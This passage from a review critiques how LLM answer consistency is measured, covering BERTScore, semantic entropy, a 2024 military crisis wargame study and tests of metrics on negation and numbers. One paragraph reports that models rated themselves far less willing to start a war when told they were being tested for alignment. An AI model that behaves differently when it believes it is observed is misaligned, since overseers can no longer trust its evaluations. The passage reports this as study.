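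The correlation of 0.71 is hard to compare with the 0.54 from 2022 because Raj and colleagues asked volunteers whether two answers were equivalent, while Wu and colleagues asked participants to rate degrees of similarity. The rating instructions illustrate a 2, for texts that are not equivalent but share some details, with "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together." Someone judging consistency might well give that pair a zero, since the birds went in opposite directions. A scale that gives credit for shared details favors metrics that do the same, so these correlations are better evidence that BERTScore tracks similarity of meaning than that it tracks consistency.

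Wu and colleagues also averaged the ratings over all the answers to a prompt, which amounts to the pairwise formula with human ratings as $f$. Against these averages, the sentence encoder was still the best existing metric, with a correlation of about 0.81. A combination of 16 statistics about the probabilities the model gave its own tokens reached 0.82. This method doesn't require repeated sampling, but it needs access to those probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Wu and colleagues recommend using human raters more often.

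### Scores with nowhere to go

Even a metric that ranks pairs reasonably well is of little use for comparing models if they all score nearly the same. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*. In Chain of Guidance, a model answers several rewordings of a question and then, for each rewording, picks the best answer from the whole list. The researchers used the results to train two smaller Llama models to be more consistent.

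The researchers measured consistency for 20 combinations of model, training method and dataset. The entailment scores ranged from 0.195 to 0.531 and the paraphrase scores from 0.265 to 0.652. The BERTScores were uniformly high, between 0.96 and 1.00, so the researchers moved them to an appendix.

BERTScore also did not reflect the effect of the training. In one experiment, Llama 2 7B Chat's entailment score rose from 0.218 to 0.421 after full training on Chain of Guidance data, while its BERTScore fell from 1.000 to 0.986.

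These BERTScores look wrong, though, as well as saturated. BERTScore normally averages 1.000 only if practically every pair of answers is identical, but the same untrained Llama model had a word-overlap score of 0.310, so its answers can't have been identical. The most likely explanations are a calculation error or an extra processing step that the paper does not describe. Either way, the figures are poor evidence of how a correctly computed BERTScore behaves.

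*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) provides a better example. The researchers put 100 multiple-choice questions to seven models, ten times each, in Standard American English and in African American English. Every model was less accurate in African American English, by 9 to 14 percentage points, and its answers varied more. The researchers measured this variation by entropy, which is 0 when all ten answers are the same and rises as they spread over more options. Entropy rose by 0.27 to 0.47, while BERTScore fell by 0.02 to 0.04.

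BERTScore changed in the right direction for all seven models, which is some evidence that it contains information about consistency. But GPT-4's score dropped by only 0.02, which is easy to dismiss as noise, while its entropy rose from 0.54 to 0.90. BERTScore was less reliable for comparisons between models. GPT-4 on African American English and Qwen 2.5 on Standard American English both scored 0.87, but their entropies were 0.90 and 0.41.

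### Grouping answers by two-way entailment

The main alternative to average similarity is semantic entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are across different meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, credit the measure to a 2023 paper by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar. They describe it as sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing the entropy of the groups.

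Two answers belong together if each entails the other. A program can avoid checking every pair by comparing each new answer with one representative of each existing group, a procedure that *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lays out. Suppose a model has answered five times when asked how long to wait before reporting someone missing:

1. "Call the police immediately."
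2. "Wait 24 hours."
3. "Ring the police straight away."
4. "Hold off for a day."
5. "Call the police immediately and have a recent photo ready."

Answer 1 starts group A. Answer 2 neither entails answer 1 nor follows from it, so it starts group B. Answer 3 and answer 1 entail each other, so answer 3 joins A. Answer 4 joins B because it and answer 2 entail each other, while it and answer 1 do not. Answer 5 entails answer 1, but answer 1 doesn't mention a photo, so it does not entail answer 5. Answer 5 therefore starts group C.

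If group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $n$ answers, the entropy is

$$-\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \log_2 \frac{n_k}{n}$$

The entropy is 0 if all the answers are in one group, and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 if all five are in separate groups. Here the groups have two, two and one members, so it is about 1.52. A person would probably put answer 5 in group A, since it gives the same advice with an extra tip. That would lower the entropy to about 0.97.

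(The disagreement in this example is not far-fetched. The prompt that Raj and colleagues used in 2023 to teach models how to shorten answers includes two sample answers to this very question, one saying 24–72 hours and the other saying as soon as possible.)

The method separates "immediately" from "wait 24 hours" however similar the rest of the wording is, but the example also shows its main weakness, which is that it separates answers that differ only in detail. Hoche and colleagues measured this weakness on 1,000 pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. Entailment classifiers gave these pairs an average agreement of only 0.29. The sentence encoder made the opposite error, scoring contradictory answers at 0.91.

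The problem gets worse with long answers, which almost never entail each other in full. When Raj and colleagues tested an untrained Llama 3 8B on questions that call for long explanations, its entailment consistency was 0.084. They found that one low-scoring answer from a trained version, about American football tactics, meant essentially the same as the reference. A GPT-4 judge also missed many matches of this kind. Entailment doesn't distinguish the details that matter in a long answer from those that don't.

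Semantic entropy also ignores how much the groups differ in meaning. It counts "wait 24 hours" and "wait 25 hours" as different meanings, just as it does "wait 24 hours" and "never report it". An average similarity can in principle give partial credit, which helps when answers contain several pieces of advice and differ in one.

Small samples cause an error in the opposite direction. Entropy tends to be too low because ten answers may not include all the meanings a model would produce. McCabe and colleagues treat this like estimating how many species live in a forest from a few sightings. One classic estimate of the total is $kn/(n - f_1)$, where $k$ is the number of groups seen, $n$ is the number of answers, and $f_1$ is the number of groups seen only once. In the example it gives 3 × 5 / (5 − 1) = 3.75 meanings, so there may be one that has not appeared yet. But the estimate relies on correct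 grouping. Answer 5 is alone in its group because of an entailment error, and this raises the estimated number of unseen meanings.

### Comparisons of the two approaches

An LLM judge can replace the entailment classifier for grouping answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of current methods, describes this approach as more flexible. In 2023, Raj and colleagues had one model cut each answer to one or two words and asked another which answers matched. The resulting entropy correlated with human labels at 0.83, compared with 0.73 for average entailment and 0.55 for paraphrase detection. Part of the improvement may come from the shortening, which removes extra details that cause entailment errors.

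Wu and colleagues' results are less favorable to semantic entropy. A version that used an entailment classifier matched their participants' ratings less well than the sentence encoder did. This is not surprising, because the ratings reflect partial similarity, which semantic entropy does not measure. Which approach looks better depends partly on whether the evaluator wants to know how much the answers differ or whether they agree at all.

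Other studies test whether disagreement among answers predicts errors, without using human judgments of consistency. Hoche and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from six models on three datasets each. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy with an entailment classifier averaged 0.610. A method based on cosine similarities from a general sentence encoder averaged 0.679, even though that encoder has trouble with contradictions. Entailment did as well (0.677 to 0.682) when the method kept the classifier's probabilities instead of forcing the answers into groups. The forced grouping therefore seems to account for a good part of semantic entropy's lower score.

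The best results came from a new encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained to place two right answers to a question close together and a wrong answer farther away. The encoder also receives the question, which helps it pick out the relevant fact. With this encoder, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726, and the score for the cosine method rose from 0.679 to 0.759. This suggests that comparing embeddings can work as a way to measure consistency, and that the problem is more that general-purpose encoders mainly represent what a text is about.

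Embeddings also require much less computation. Checking every pair of 20 answers for entailment in both directions takes 380 runs of the classifier, while an encoder needs only 20. *HEDGE* (2025), a system for detecting errors in answers about images, supports both kinds of grouping and notes the same difference in computation. In Hoche and colleagues' tests, entailment took 1.1 to 1.2 seconds per question and the new encoder took 0.03 seconds. The difference hardly matters for a hundred questions, but a million would take about two weeks with entailment and about eight hours with the encoder.

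Some methods combine the two approaches:

- *Cleanse* (2025) groups answers by two-way entailment and then uses embeddings to calculate what share of the total similarity lies within the groups. This restores some of the partial credit that entropy throws away.
- *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) computes semantic entropy but groups answers by cosine similarity, with a multilingual encoder and a threshold of 0.75 that the researchers chose with help from native speakers.

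The second design is riskier. If its encoder behaved like the one that gave contradictory answers a similarity score of 0.91, a threshold of 0.75 would put "Paris" and "Madrid" in the same group, and the entropy would be 0.

### Consistency without accuracy

Agreement can't prove that answers are right, and the 2022 study and its 2023 follow-up both found hardly any relation between consistency and accuracy. In the 2022 study, human labels of consistency had a correlation of −0.10 with each of two accuracy scores. Raj and colleagues concluded that consistency and accuracy are independent properties. Wu and colleagues also argue that consistency is a separate property, even if it sometimes predicts accuracy.

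The evidence for full independence is weaker than it appears, because noise in the accuracy scores could hide a real relation. The two scores were themselves automatic comparisons with reference answers, and their correlation with each other was only 0.48.

If a question has exactly one right answer, two contradictory answers can't both be right, so the share of answers in the largest matching group is an upper limit on accuracy. A model whose answers split 60–40 between two options is right at most 60% of the time. Inconsistency can therefore reveal errors. This limit doesn't apply when a question has many right answers. McCabe and colleagues built a small test set of such questions, including one with 722 acceptable kinds of answer. A model that gave a different acceptable answer each time would have high entropy but make no mistakes.

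The Chain of Guidance study includes a more direct check, using human labels of answers as right or wrong. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B Chat was right 49.9% of the time, and it was right on both wordings of a question in 32.6% of pairs. The second figure would have been about 25% if being right on one wording had no bearing on being right on the other, and about 50% if rewording never changed whether the model was right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 52.3% but left the share of doubly correct pairs at 32.5%, so a model can become slightly more accurate without becoming more reliably right when users phrase things differently. With Chain of Guidance data, the figures were 53.1% and 34.7%.

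One of the questions was when the Earth is closest to the Sun. The untrained model answered January, which is correct, for one wording and July for another. Any method that detected the contradiction would have flagged an error without showing which answer was wrong.

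## Measuring inconsistent advice in simulated military crises

By 2024 several armed forces were testing language models as planning aids, and researchers had begun to run the models through wargames, simulated conflicts in which a player decides what a country should do. Earlier wargame studies made the models choose from a fixed list of actions. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) let five models answer in their own words and used BERTScore to measure how much the advice varied. They concluded that the models were inconsistent enough to warrant caution before they are used in high-stakes decisions.

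The study is unusually well documented. It includes a calibration of the score, a failed trial of an alternative, and pairs of answers printed next to their scores, so a reader can check how well the scores support the conclusion.

### The scenario and the score

The prompt makes the model an adviser to the US president during a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Chinese militia boats are crowding a US naval task force, a destroyer with a mechanical fault is trying to return to port, and the militia has fired light weapons at a US helicopter without hurting anyone. The model has to recommend "one to a few" courses of action in a single paragraph and add a short justification.

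In each simulation, the researchers sampled 20 answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 1.0. The inconsistency score is 1 minus the average rescaled BERTScore (F1) across all 190 pairs of answers. Identical answers score 0, and unrelated texts, such as "I like apples" and "she dislikes driving", score about 1. The encoder was the version of DeBERTa that BERTScore's developers recommend, which has extra training on entailment. The researchers ran 20 simulations for each model and setting, so each average covers 400 answers.

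They then varied the set-up in several ways:

- Two continuations of the crisis, in which a US destroyer opens fire on militia boats and kills Chinese fishermen. In one, China calls for calm and its boats withdraw. In the other, it claims control of Taiwan's airspace and the seas around the island.
- Colours in place of the countries' names.
- Temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2.
- Twenty rewordings of the prompt with the same meaning ("Level One"), answered at temperature 0.
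- Twenty prompts with larger changes ("Level Two"), also at temperature 0. These combined five crises, two countries to advise and two roles, either adviser or automatic decision-maker.

### Calibrating the score

A score such as 0.4 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, so Shrivastava and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer every TruthfulQA question at four lengths and then alter each answer in a controlled way. They scored each altered answer against the original.

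| Alteration | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "running a red light" becomes "running a crimson light" | 0.08 |
| Restructured sentences | Barack Obama's age comes before his date of birth instead of after it | 0.17 |
| Changed meaning | George Washington Carver's peanut butter becomes Milton Hershey's chocolate | 0.37 |

A fourth alteration added an irrelevant sentence, often about bananas or elephants. Its effect was smaller in longer answers, while the effects of the other three alterations hardly varied with length.

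The researchers treated two answers as differing at least somewhat in meaning if they scored above 0.25. They called this threshold conservative, but a more cautious one would have been higher, because 0.25 is closer to the average score for restructured sentences than to the average for sentences with changed meaning. They also reported no error rates, such as the share of restructured answers that scored above 0.25.

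Still, few papers that use BERTScore calibrate it at all. The threshold also comes from the same encoder and rescaling as the experiment.

### What the models did

The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All are long superseded, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

All five models scored well above 0.25 in the initial crisis. GPT-4 was the most inconsistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the least inconsistent. The highest average for any set of 20 answers was 0.73. Every model's scores fell in both continuations. Hiding the countries' names made no significant difference in most cases, although it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both continuations.

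Lower temperatures gave lower inconsistency scores, but even at 0.2 the OpenAI models stayed above the level the researchers expected for answers with the same meaning. Level One rewordings produced about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2, or less for GPT-4. Level Two changes produced about as much as temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8 for most models. The researchers left Claude out of the temperature and rewording experiments for technical reasons.

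The abstract makes the stronger claim that prompts of equivalent meaning can cause more inconsistency than temperature does. The detailed results support this only for very low temperatures, unless Level Two prompts also count as equivalent. They probably shouldn't, since good advisers to the presidents of China and the US might well recommend different things. Shrivastava and colleagues list the assumption of equivalence among their limitations.

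### Reading the pairs

The researchers also read answers themselves and reported that the models' recommended courses of action "share few to no similarities". The paper prints nine pairs of answers with their scores. The last column below shows whether, on a plain reading, one government could carry out both plans.

| Score | Model | First plan | Second plan | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
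| 0.15 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Open direct channels and send more ships | The same, almost word for word | yes |
| 0.25 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Express regret, propose talks, hold position | The same, with stricter orders on when to engage | yes |
| 0.39 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Open direct channels, seek a diplomatic solution | Request a ceasefire and negotiations | yes |
| 0.47 | GPT-4o | Talk, and send air and naval reinforcements | Talk, and send electronic warfare and unmanned systems | yes |
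| 0.53 | GPT-4o mini | Send more ships but propose a meeting on maritime safety | Send more ships and hold live-fire exercises near the adversary | hardly |
| 0.65 | GPT-4o | Pull the task force back and talk | Keep the task force in a defensive posture, reinforce the destroyer and talk | no |
| 0.72 | GPT-4o mini | Send enough ships for "overwhelming force" | Move the task force away | no |
| 0.73 | GPT-4 | Turn to the UN, strengthen the task force, withdraw the faulty destroyer | Turn to the UN, set up a hotline, buy automated defences for the task force | mostly |
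| 0.83 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Keep up the military pressure | Stop the hazardous manoeuvres and let the destroyer pass | no |

Except for the GPT-4 pair, the score separates compatible plans from conflicting ones, which is some evidence that it contains useful information. But nine pairs chosen as illustrations can't prove much, and two of the conflicting pairs (0.53 and 0.83) come from the Level Two experiment, where different advice may have been appropriate.

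The dividing line in the table is also at about 0.5, twice the threshold of 0.25. The pairs at 0.25 and 0.39 differ in meaning, as the threshold implies, but only in details that a president would probably not regard as a change of advice. So a score above 0.25 may well reflect some difference in meaning but not inconsistent decisions.

The GPT-4 pair is the hardest to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion, because they chose it to illustrate the most inconsistent set of answers. Both plans seek help from the UN and strengthen the same task force. They differ in specifics, such as the second plan's $200 million budget and its permission to use flares and sound cannons. Yet the pair's score for inconsistency was about twice the average for answers that GPT-4o mini had rewritten to change their meaning. It was also higher than the score for a pair in which one plan sends more ships and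 the other moves the ships away.

### Why the threshold may not transfer

The calibration mostly changed one thing at a time. The synonym edits kept the sentence structure, the restructured answers kept the words, and GPT-4o mini was told to keep the structure as intact as possible when it changed the meaning. But two separately sampled crisis plans can differ in wording, order, level of detail and substance at once. A score of 0.73 combines these differences, so it does not mean the plans differ twice as much in meaning as the two statements about peanut butter and chocolate.

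The calibration also lacks the most relevant comparison, between two versions of the same plan, each written from scratch. Without it, we cannot know how high two equivalent plans would score.

Later work suggests that two responses giving the same advice could score well above 0.25. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, reused the score and its code to compare models' psychiatric advice with experts' answers. In one case the expert answer was "Call 911 for a wellness check", and GPT-4o recommended contacting emergency services immediately for a welfare check. They counted the reply as correct, but its inconsistency score was 0.57. Part of that score comes from the reply being longer than the expert's answer. Two crisis plans by the same model are usually closer in length, so the right threshold for them may be lower than 0.57, but 0.25 looks too low.

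A model's habitual phrasing can also distort comparisons between models. Both of Claude's answers in the 0.25 pair begin "I recommend a three-pronged approach" and list three numbered steps in the same order. A model that reuses a template will get a lower inconsistency score than one that varies its phrasing, even if the two models' advice is equally stable. This may explain part of Claude's good result, though a single pair can't show how much.

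### Different plans or inconsistent ones

Even with a perfect measure of meaning, a harder problem would remain, because a crisis has many defensible responses and two advisers could recommend different ones without either being wrong. Most TruthfulQA questions, by contrast, have one correct answer.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks by what kind of variation in the output is useful. No variation is useful for a factual question with a single answer. Different strategies are useful for a design problem, and different views are useful for a request for advice. By this scheme, Shrivastava and colleagues calibrated their score mostly on single-answer factual questions and applied it to a mixture of design problems and requests for advice.

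Jain and colleagues also tested how well automatic measures identify differences that people find meaningful. Eleven annotators labelled 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as the same or different. The distance between whole-text embeddings correlated at 0.78 with the majority label. LLM judges given information about which kind of difference mattered for each task reached 0.90 to 0.94. Embedding distance did worst on questions with a single right answer (0.43), but this figure is rough because there were only 15 pairs per kind of task. The test did not include BERTScore.

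The wargame prompt makes the problem worse by limiting each answer to "one to a few" recommendations in one paragraph. Suppose a model always draws on the same ten measures and recommends four of them at random each time. Two of its answers would share only 1.6 measures on average. They would look very different and get a high inconsistency score, even though the ten measures behind them had not changed.

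Two results in the study fit this explanation. The first is the drop in inconsistency in the continuations, which the researchers themselves attribute to a smaller range of reasonable decisions. If they are right, the score depends partly on how many good options a situation offers, which is a property of the situation and not of the model. (The continuation prompts also included an earlier answer by the same model, which may have given it a style to copy.)

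The second comes from an extra experiment in which the models ranked 19 given actions, from a high-level visit to a full nuclear attack. The inconsistency score measured how far two rankings disagreed, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for exactly opposite ones. GPT-4, the most inconsistent model in free text, was among the least inconsistent in this experiment, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most inconsistent. GPT-4's preferences may therefore have been fairly stable even though what it chose to mention varied. The comparison isn't decisive, because any sensible model ranks a nuclear attack near the bottom, which makes all rankings somewhat alike.

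Variation can still be harmful. A staff that asks for many plans and compares them may welcome a varied set, but a president who asks once gets whichever plan the model produces. If the possible plans include both "send more ships" and "move the ships away", as in the 0.72 pair, chance determines which one the president gets. Users need to know how often plans conflict like this, which an average over 190 pairs doesn't measure.

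### The researchers' defence

Shrivastava and colleagues give three main arguments for their method. One is the calibration, which does show that the score rises more with changes in a text's meaning than with light edits to its wording. Another is their own reading of the answers. They acknowledge that other metrics were available but don't expect a different robust metric to change the results, since they confirmed the inconsistency by eye. The conflicting pairs in the table support them on this. However, they do not report how many pairs they read or what they counted as inconsistent, and their reading produced no independent labels to compare with the scores.

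The third argument is that the researchers tried the obvious alternative, grouping answers by two-way entailment, and it failed. They calculated the share of pairs that fell into different groups, but nearly every answer ended up in a group of its own, so the results were too high to reveal any difference between models or settings. They then relaxed the rule, requiring entailment in only one direction and no contradiction in either. The results were still too high to be useful because most pairs were neutral both ways, meaning that neither answer entailed or contradicted the other. The researchers attribute this to the length of the answers, a known difficulty for entailment.

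This is a good reason not to use entailment groups on long answers, but a weaker reason to use BERTScore. A metric that gives models different scores is more convenient than one that gives them all the same score, but the differences could still come from style or level of detail.

If most pairs of plans in the failed trial really were neutral, they differed without contradicting each other, as one would expect from a model that picks from a long list of reasonable measures. The share of pairs labelled as contradictions would have been a useful second score. It would also have needed checking, because entailment classifiers learn mostly from short descriptive sentences and may not label incompatible orders such as "pull back" and "hold position" as contradictions.

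The method's later use gives it some support. Lamparth and colleagues say it replicated experts' labels of safe and unsafe replies to people in mental health emergencies, though they give no figures. In their own psychiatric examples, low inconsistency scores always went with a correct answer, while high scores went with both correct and incorrect ones. They argue that rejecting some good answers is acceptable if bad ones are rarely approved. That is reasonable when low scores are used to approve answers, but the wargame study bases its conclusion on high scores, which were less reliable in these examples.

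### Later measurements of the same problem

Newer studies of models in crises have mostly returned to answers that a program can compare directly. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios with fixed options. In the scenarios about escalation, the five options range from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Varying the countries and framings produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times at a temperature of 1.

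All five answers agreed on 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. In one example, Llama 4 Maverick recommended threatening conventional force in four answers and using it in the fifth. These disagreements can't come from differences in wording or detail, so they are better evidence of inconsistent decisions than a high BERTScore is. They suggest that the broad conclusion of the 2024 study was right and still applies to some more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the order of the options changed at random on every run, so some of the disagreement may come from models favoring certain positions in the list.

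Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list of options may leave out what a model would otherwise have recommended. To check for this, they reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added to the list.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, instead had twenty models rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when the prompt began with a sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. An inconsistency score based on BERTScore could have shown that the answers changed, but not that they became less warlike.

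Both papers cite the wargame study as finding that models respond inconsistently in simulated crises. Jensen and colleagues say it shows that rewording a prompt or running it again "changes the decisions models make". The study's main experiments measured how similar the answers' text was, and the conclusion that the decisions changed depends on the threshold and the researchers' own reading.

Researchers can keep free text without relying on that step by measuring the text and the decision separately. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for repeated decisions, using one metric for whether answers stay close in meaning and others for whether the model selects the same action. Some models gave very similar answers when a single prompt was repeated, but often changed their chosen action when the prompt carried over information from earlier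 turns.

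## High similarity despite a changed meaning

A single word can reverse the meaning of a text, but BERTScore averages over every token. Suppose a reference and a candidate have 20 tokens each, and 19 match with a similarity of 1.0 while the one that decides the meaning matches at 0.6. Precision and recall are then both (19 × 1.0 + 0.6) / 20 = 0.98, and so is F1. In texts of 200 tokens, the same change would give 0.998.

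The effect varies with the kind of error (the similarities here are again invented):

- A missing "not" lowers only the recall. If "Do not drive after taking this" becomes "Do drive after taking this", every token in the candidate still has a counterpart in the reference. With 20 tokens in the reference, recall is 0.98, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.99.
- A tenfold dose swaps one number for another in the same place, as when "5 mg" becomes "50 mg". Encoders tend to give such tokens similar embeddings, so 0.9 may be more realistic than 0.6. F1 is then 0.995.
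- A swapped name, such as "Mr Evans" for "Mr Adams", behaves much like a swapped number.
- Reversed roles need no new words. Like the two flights between New York and Florida, "The nurse warned the surgeon" and "The surgeon warned the nurse" contain the same tokens and can score close to 1.

Real scores usually fall a bit further than this, because changing one word also shifts the embeddings of the words around it. But words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings, since people use words like "safe" and "dangerous" in much the same sentences. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of translations of emotional text, uses this similarity to explain why translations with one sentiment-critical word wrong still had an average BERTScore of 0.85. None of the three metrics in its title could distinguish these errors from mistranslations of words that had no effect on the sentiment.

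Idf weighting gives rare tokens more weight, so it should make BERTScore more sensitive to changes in unusual names and numbers. But it makes the score even less sensitive to a missing "not", because "not" is a common word.

### Numbers

Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, tested BERTScore on financial text. "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" scored 0.97 against the same sentence with 20%. BERTScore can also give a larger error a higher score than a smaller one. "Revenue increased by 4%" scored 0.9639 against a version with 3.56% and 0.9764 against a version with 40%.

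Huang and colleagues give two reasons why BERTScore can stay high when a number changes. BERT's tokenizer splits 3.56 into "3", "." and "56", so the encoder never receives the value as a unit, and greedy matching pairs 4 with 40 at a high similarity.

The splitting explains the odd ranking well. 3.56 takes three tokens, while 4 and 40 take one each, so the score partly reflects how the numbers are written. Greedy matching seems less important. Every other token in the 4% and 40% sentences has an exact counterpart, so strict one-to-one matching would also pair 4 with 40. The score for that pair is high because the two numbers have similar embeddings.

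To test this on a larger scale, the researchers took 9,227 sentences from social media, financial news and company filings and made altered versions of them. They moved some numbers up or down at random and changed others according to rules, such as turning 1,000 into 10,000 or shifting a date by a few years. They used GPT-4o mini to filter out implausible results. A good metric should give higher scores to versions with smaller changes.

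| Test (with 12-layer BERT) | Random changes | Rule-based changes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the closest version of a sentence score higher than the farthest? | 92% | 83% |
| Kendall correlation when ranking all versions of a sentence | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Given altered versions of two different sentences, does the smaller change score higher? | 67% | 48% |

Guessing would get 50% in the first and last tests and a correlation of 0 in the other. The 92% favors BERTScore, since it shows that the score usually moves in the right direction when only the number changes. But evaluators usually compare scores across different questions and references, which is closer to the last test.

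However, the 48% probably exaggerates the problem. Huang and colleagues measured changes by the absolute difference, so a change from $5 to $50 counted as smaller than one from $10,000 to $10,100. Their definition also gives "15M" the value 15. If they applied it throughout, rewriting 110 million as 0.11 billion counted as a large change, though the amount is the same. Even a perfect judge of financial meaning would do badly on such pairs. But some of the failure is surely real, because one wrong number lowers a short sentence's score more than a long one's.

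The study tested two encoders, the 12-layer BERT and FinBERT, a version of BERT trained further on financial documents. Their results differed by less than two percentage points, so the extra financial training had little effect. The study did not test the larger encoders that BERTScore's developers recommend, so its results may not apply to them.

### Negation, opposites and word order

Researchers noticed the problem with negation early. In *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022) damaged 2,000 news texts in several ways, including negation, and scored each against the original. They used BERTScore with a DeBERTa encoder, rescaled so that unrelated texts should score about 0. Negated texts still averaged between 0.81 and 0.86 on BERTScore, BLEU and two other metrics.

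The wargame study by Shrivastava and colleagues used the same encoder and rescaling. On its inconsistency scale, the negated news texts would score 0.14 to 0.19, below the threshold of 0.25 and about the same as the average for sentences that were only restructured. So the threshold could miss reversals of meaning as well as flag harmless differences.

BERTScore was better at detecting other kinds of damage. It fell to about zero as Koch and colleagues deleted more words or repeated a phrase more often, while two metrics trained to imitate human ratings stayed much higher on the repeated phrases. But when the researchers shuffled all the words, BERTScore stayed above 0.2.

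They collected no human ratings, so it is unclear how far the scores should have fallen. Their negation tool was also experimental and sometimes negated only part of a sentence. In one example, the original text described a footballer as quick, "a very complete player" and in great form. The tool changed only the second of these three claims, to "not a very complete player", so a fairly high score is reasonable there.

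Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025) compared 18 measures on text and computer code in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*. For text, they applied automatic edits to 1,563 short descriptions of programming tasks and had people check a sample of 163 pairs for each kind of edit. The table shows average scores for BERTScore and two LLM judges.

| Second sentence | BERTScore | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
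|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms substituted | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Opposites substituted | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Words shuffled | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

Nikiema and colleagues call BERTScore's results a "catastrophic failure" and report an average false-positive rate of 96.2% for this family of methods. Much of that rate is due to the scale, because raw BERTScores for unrelated sentences are normally around 0.8 and any cutoff near that level counts almost every pair as similar.

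The order of the scores is a better reason for concern, because rescaling would not change it. Sentences with the opposite meaning scored higher than sentences with the same meaning, probably because the synonym edits changed more words. BLEU, which measures word overlap, was 0.44 for the synonym pairs and 0.79 for the negated pairs.

Both LLM judges ranked the synonym pairs far above the opposites, but they were less stable. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again with the same kind of prompt, its average score for unrelated sentences fell from 0.27 to 0.00.

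The newest of these tests has results more favorable to BERTScore. In *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, Mehta, Ojo and Curry (2026) used a small Llama model to alter answers from four question-answering datasets. They selected 500 altered answers and judged by hand whether each still matched the original. They then calculated the probability that a metric scored a randomly chosen matching pair above a randomly chosen non-matching pair, where 0.5 is chance.

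Versions of BERTScore ranked near the top of the 19 metrics overall. They handled changes between active and passive voice and between direct and indirect speech well (0.74 to 0.85), and the recall version scored 0.771 on synonyms. In examples from the original BERTScore paper, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that it could match "opinion in Hungary" with "Hungarian view" while a version of BLEU could not.

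BERTScore's precision scored 0.381 on negation, and its recall scored 0.297. Both are below chance (0.5), so reversing the score would have worked better. This can happen when keeping a meaning takes more rewording than flipping it. For example, turning "alive" into "not dead" keeps the meaning but changes more of the wording than adding "not" would. Results for reordered sentences were also below chance, at 0.416 to 0.444. These figures are rough because there were only about 55 pairs, on average, for each kind of change.

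BERTScore's dependence on shared words varies with the test. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, compared each sentence with a paraphrase that shared few of its words and a non-paraphrase that shared many. On a dataset they had partly machine-translated, the BERT-based metrics clearly scored the non-paraphrases higher. On PAWS, a standard set of adversarial pairs, the metrics scored the true paraphrases slightly higher on average.

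These studies all show how scores respond to inserted errors, but not how often such errors occur in ordinary model output. They do occur in practice. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes an automatic transcript of a story about Easter Island that omits the word "didn't", which changes the meaning from people not knowing some secrets to people knowing them.

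### Scores for uninformative text

Evaluators can interpret a score better if they also compute it for answers that contain no information about the question. Researchers have done this for brain decoding, in which a program tries to use recordings of brain activity to reconstruct the words a person is hearing. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey, lists results for three decoders that received random noise instead of the recordings. Their BERTScores were 79.4, 81.9 and 82.5 out of 100, even though their word error rates ranged from 99% to 265%. A rate above 100% means that there were more errors than words in the correct text.

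The brain-decoding study with the Easter Island transcript found the same for outputs that did not change, whatever the recording contained. It attributes their scores partly to short, common phrases, which resemble a small part of almost any text.

Most of those 80 points are probably the floor of the raw scale, and rescaling would remove them. But papers often report raw scores without a baseline. Suppose a chatbot answered every health question with "It's best to ask your doctor about this." Its raw BERTScore against a set of expert answers might well be above 0.8, and a reader would need to know that to interpret another chatbot's 0.86.

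The encoder also affects how well BERTScore detects nonsense. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) tested whether BERTScore could separate valid generated text from text with added noise in several languages. With some encoders, it did no better than random guessing. The pattern of errors suggested that the scores depended more on which tokens were present than on their order.

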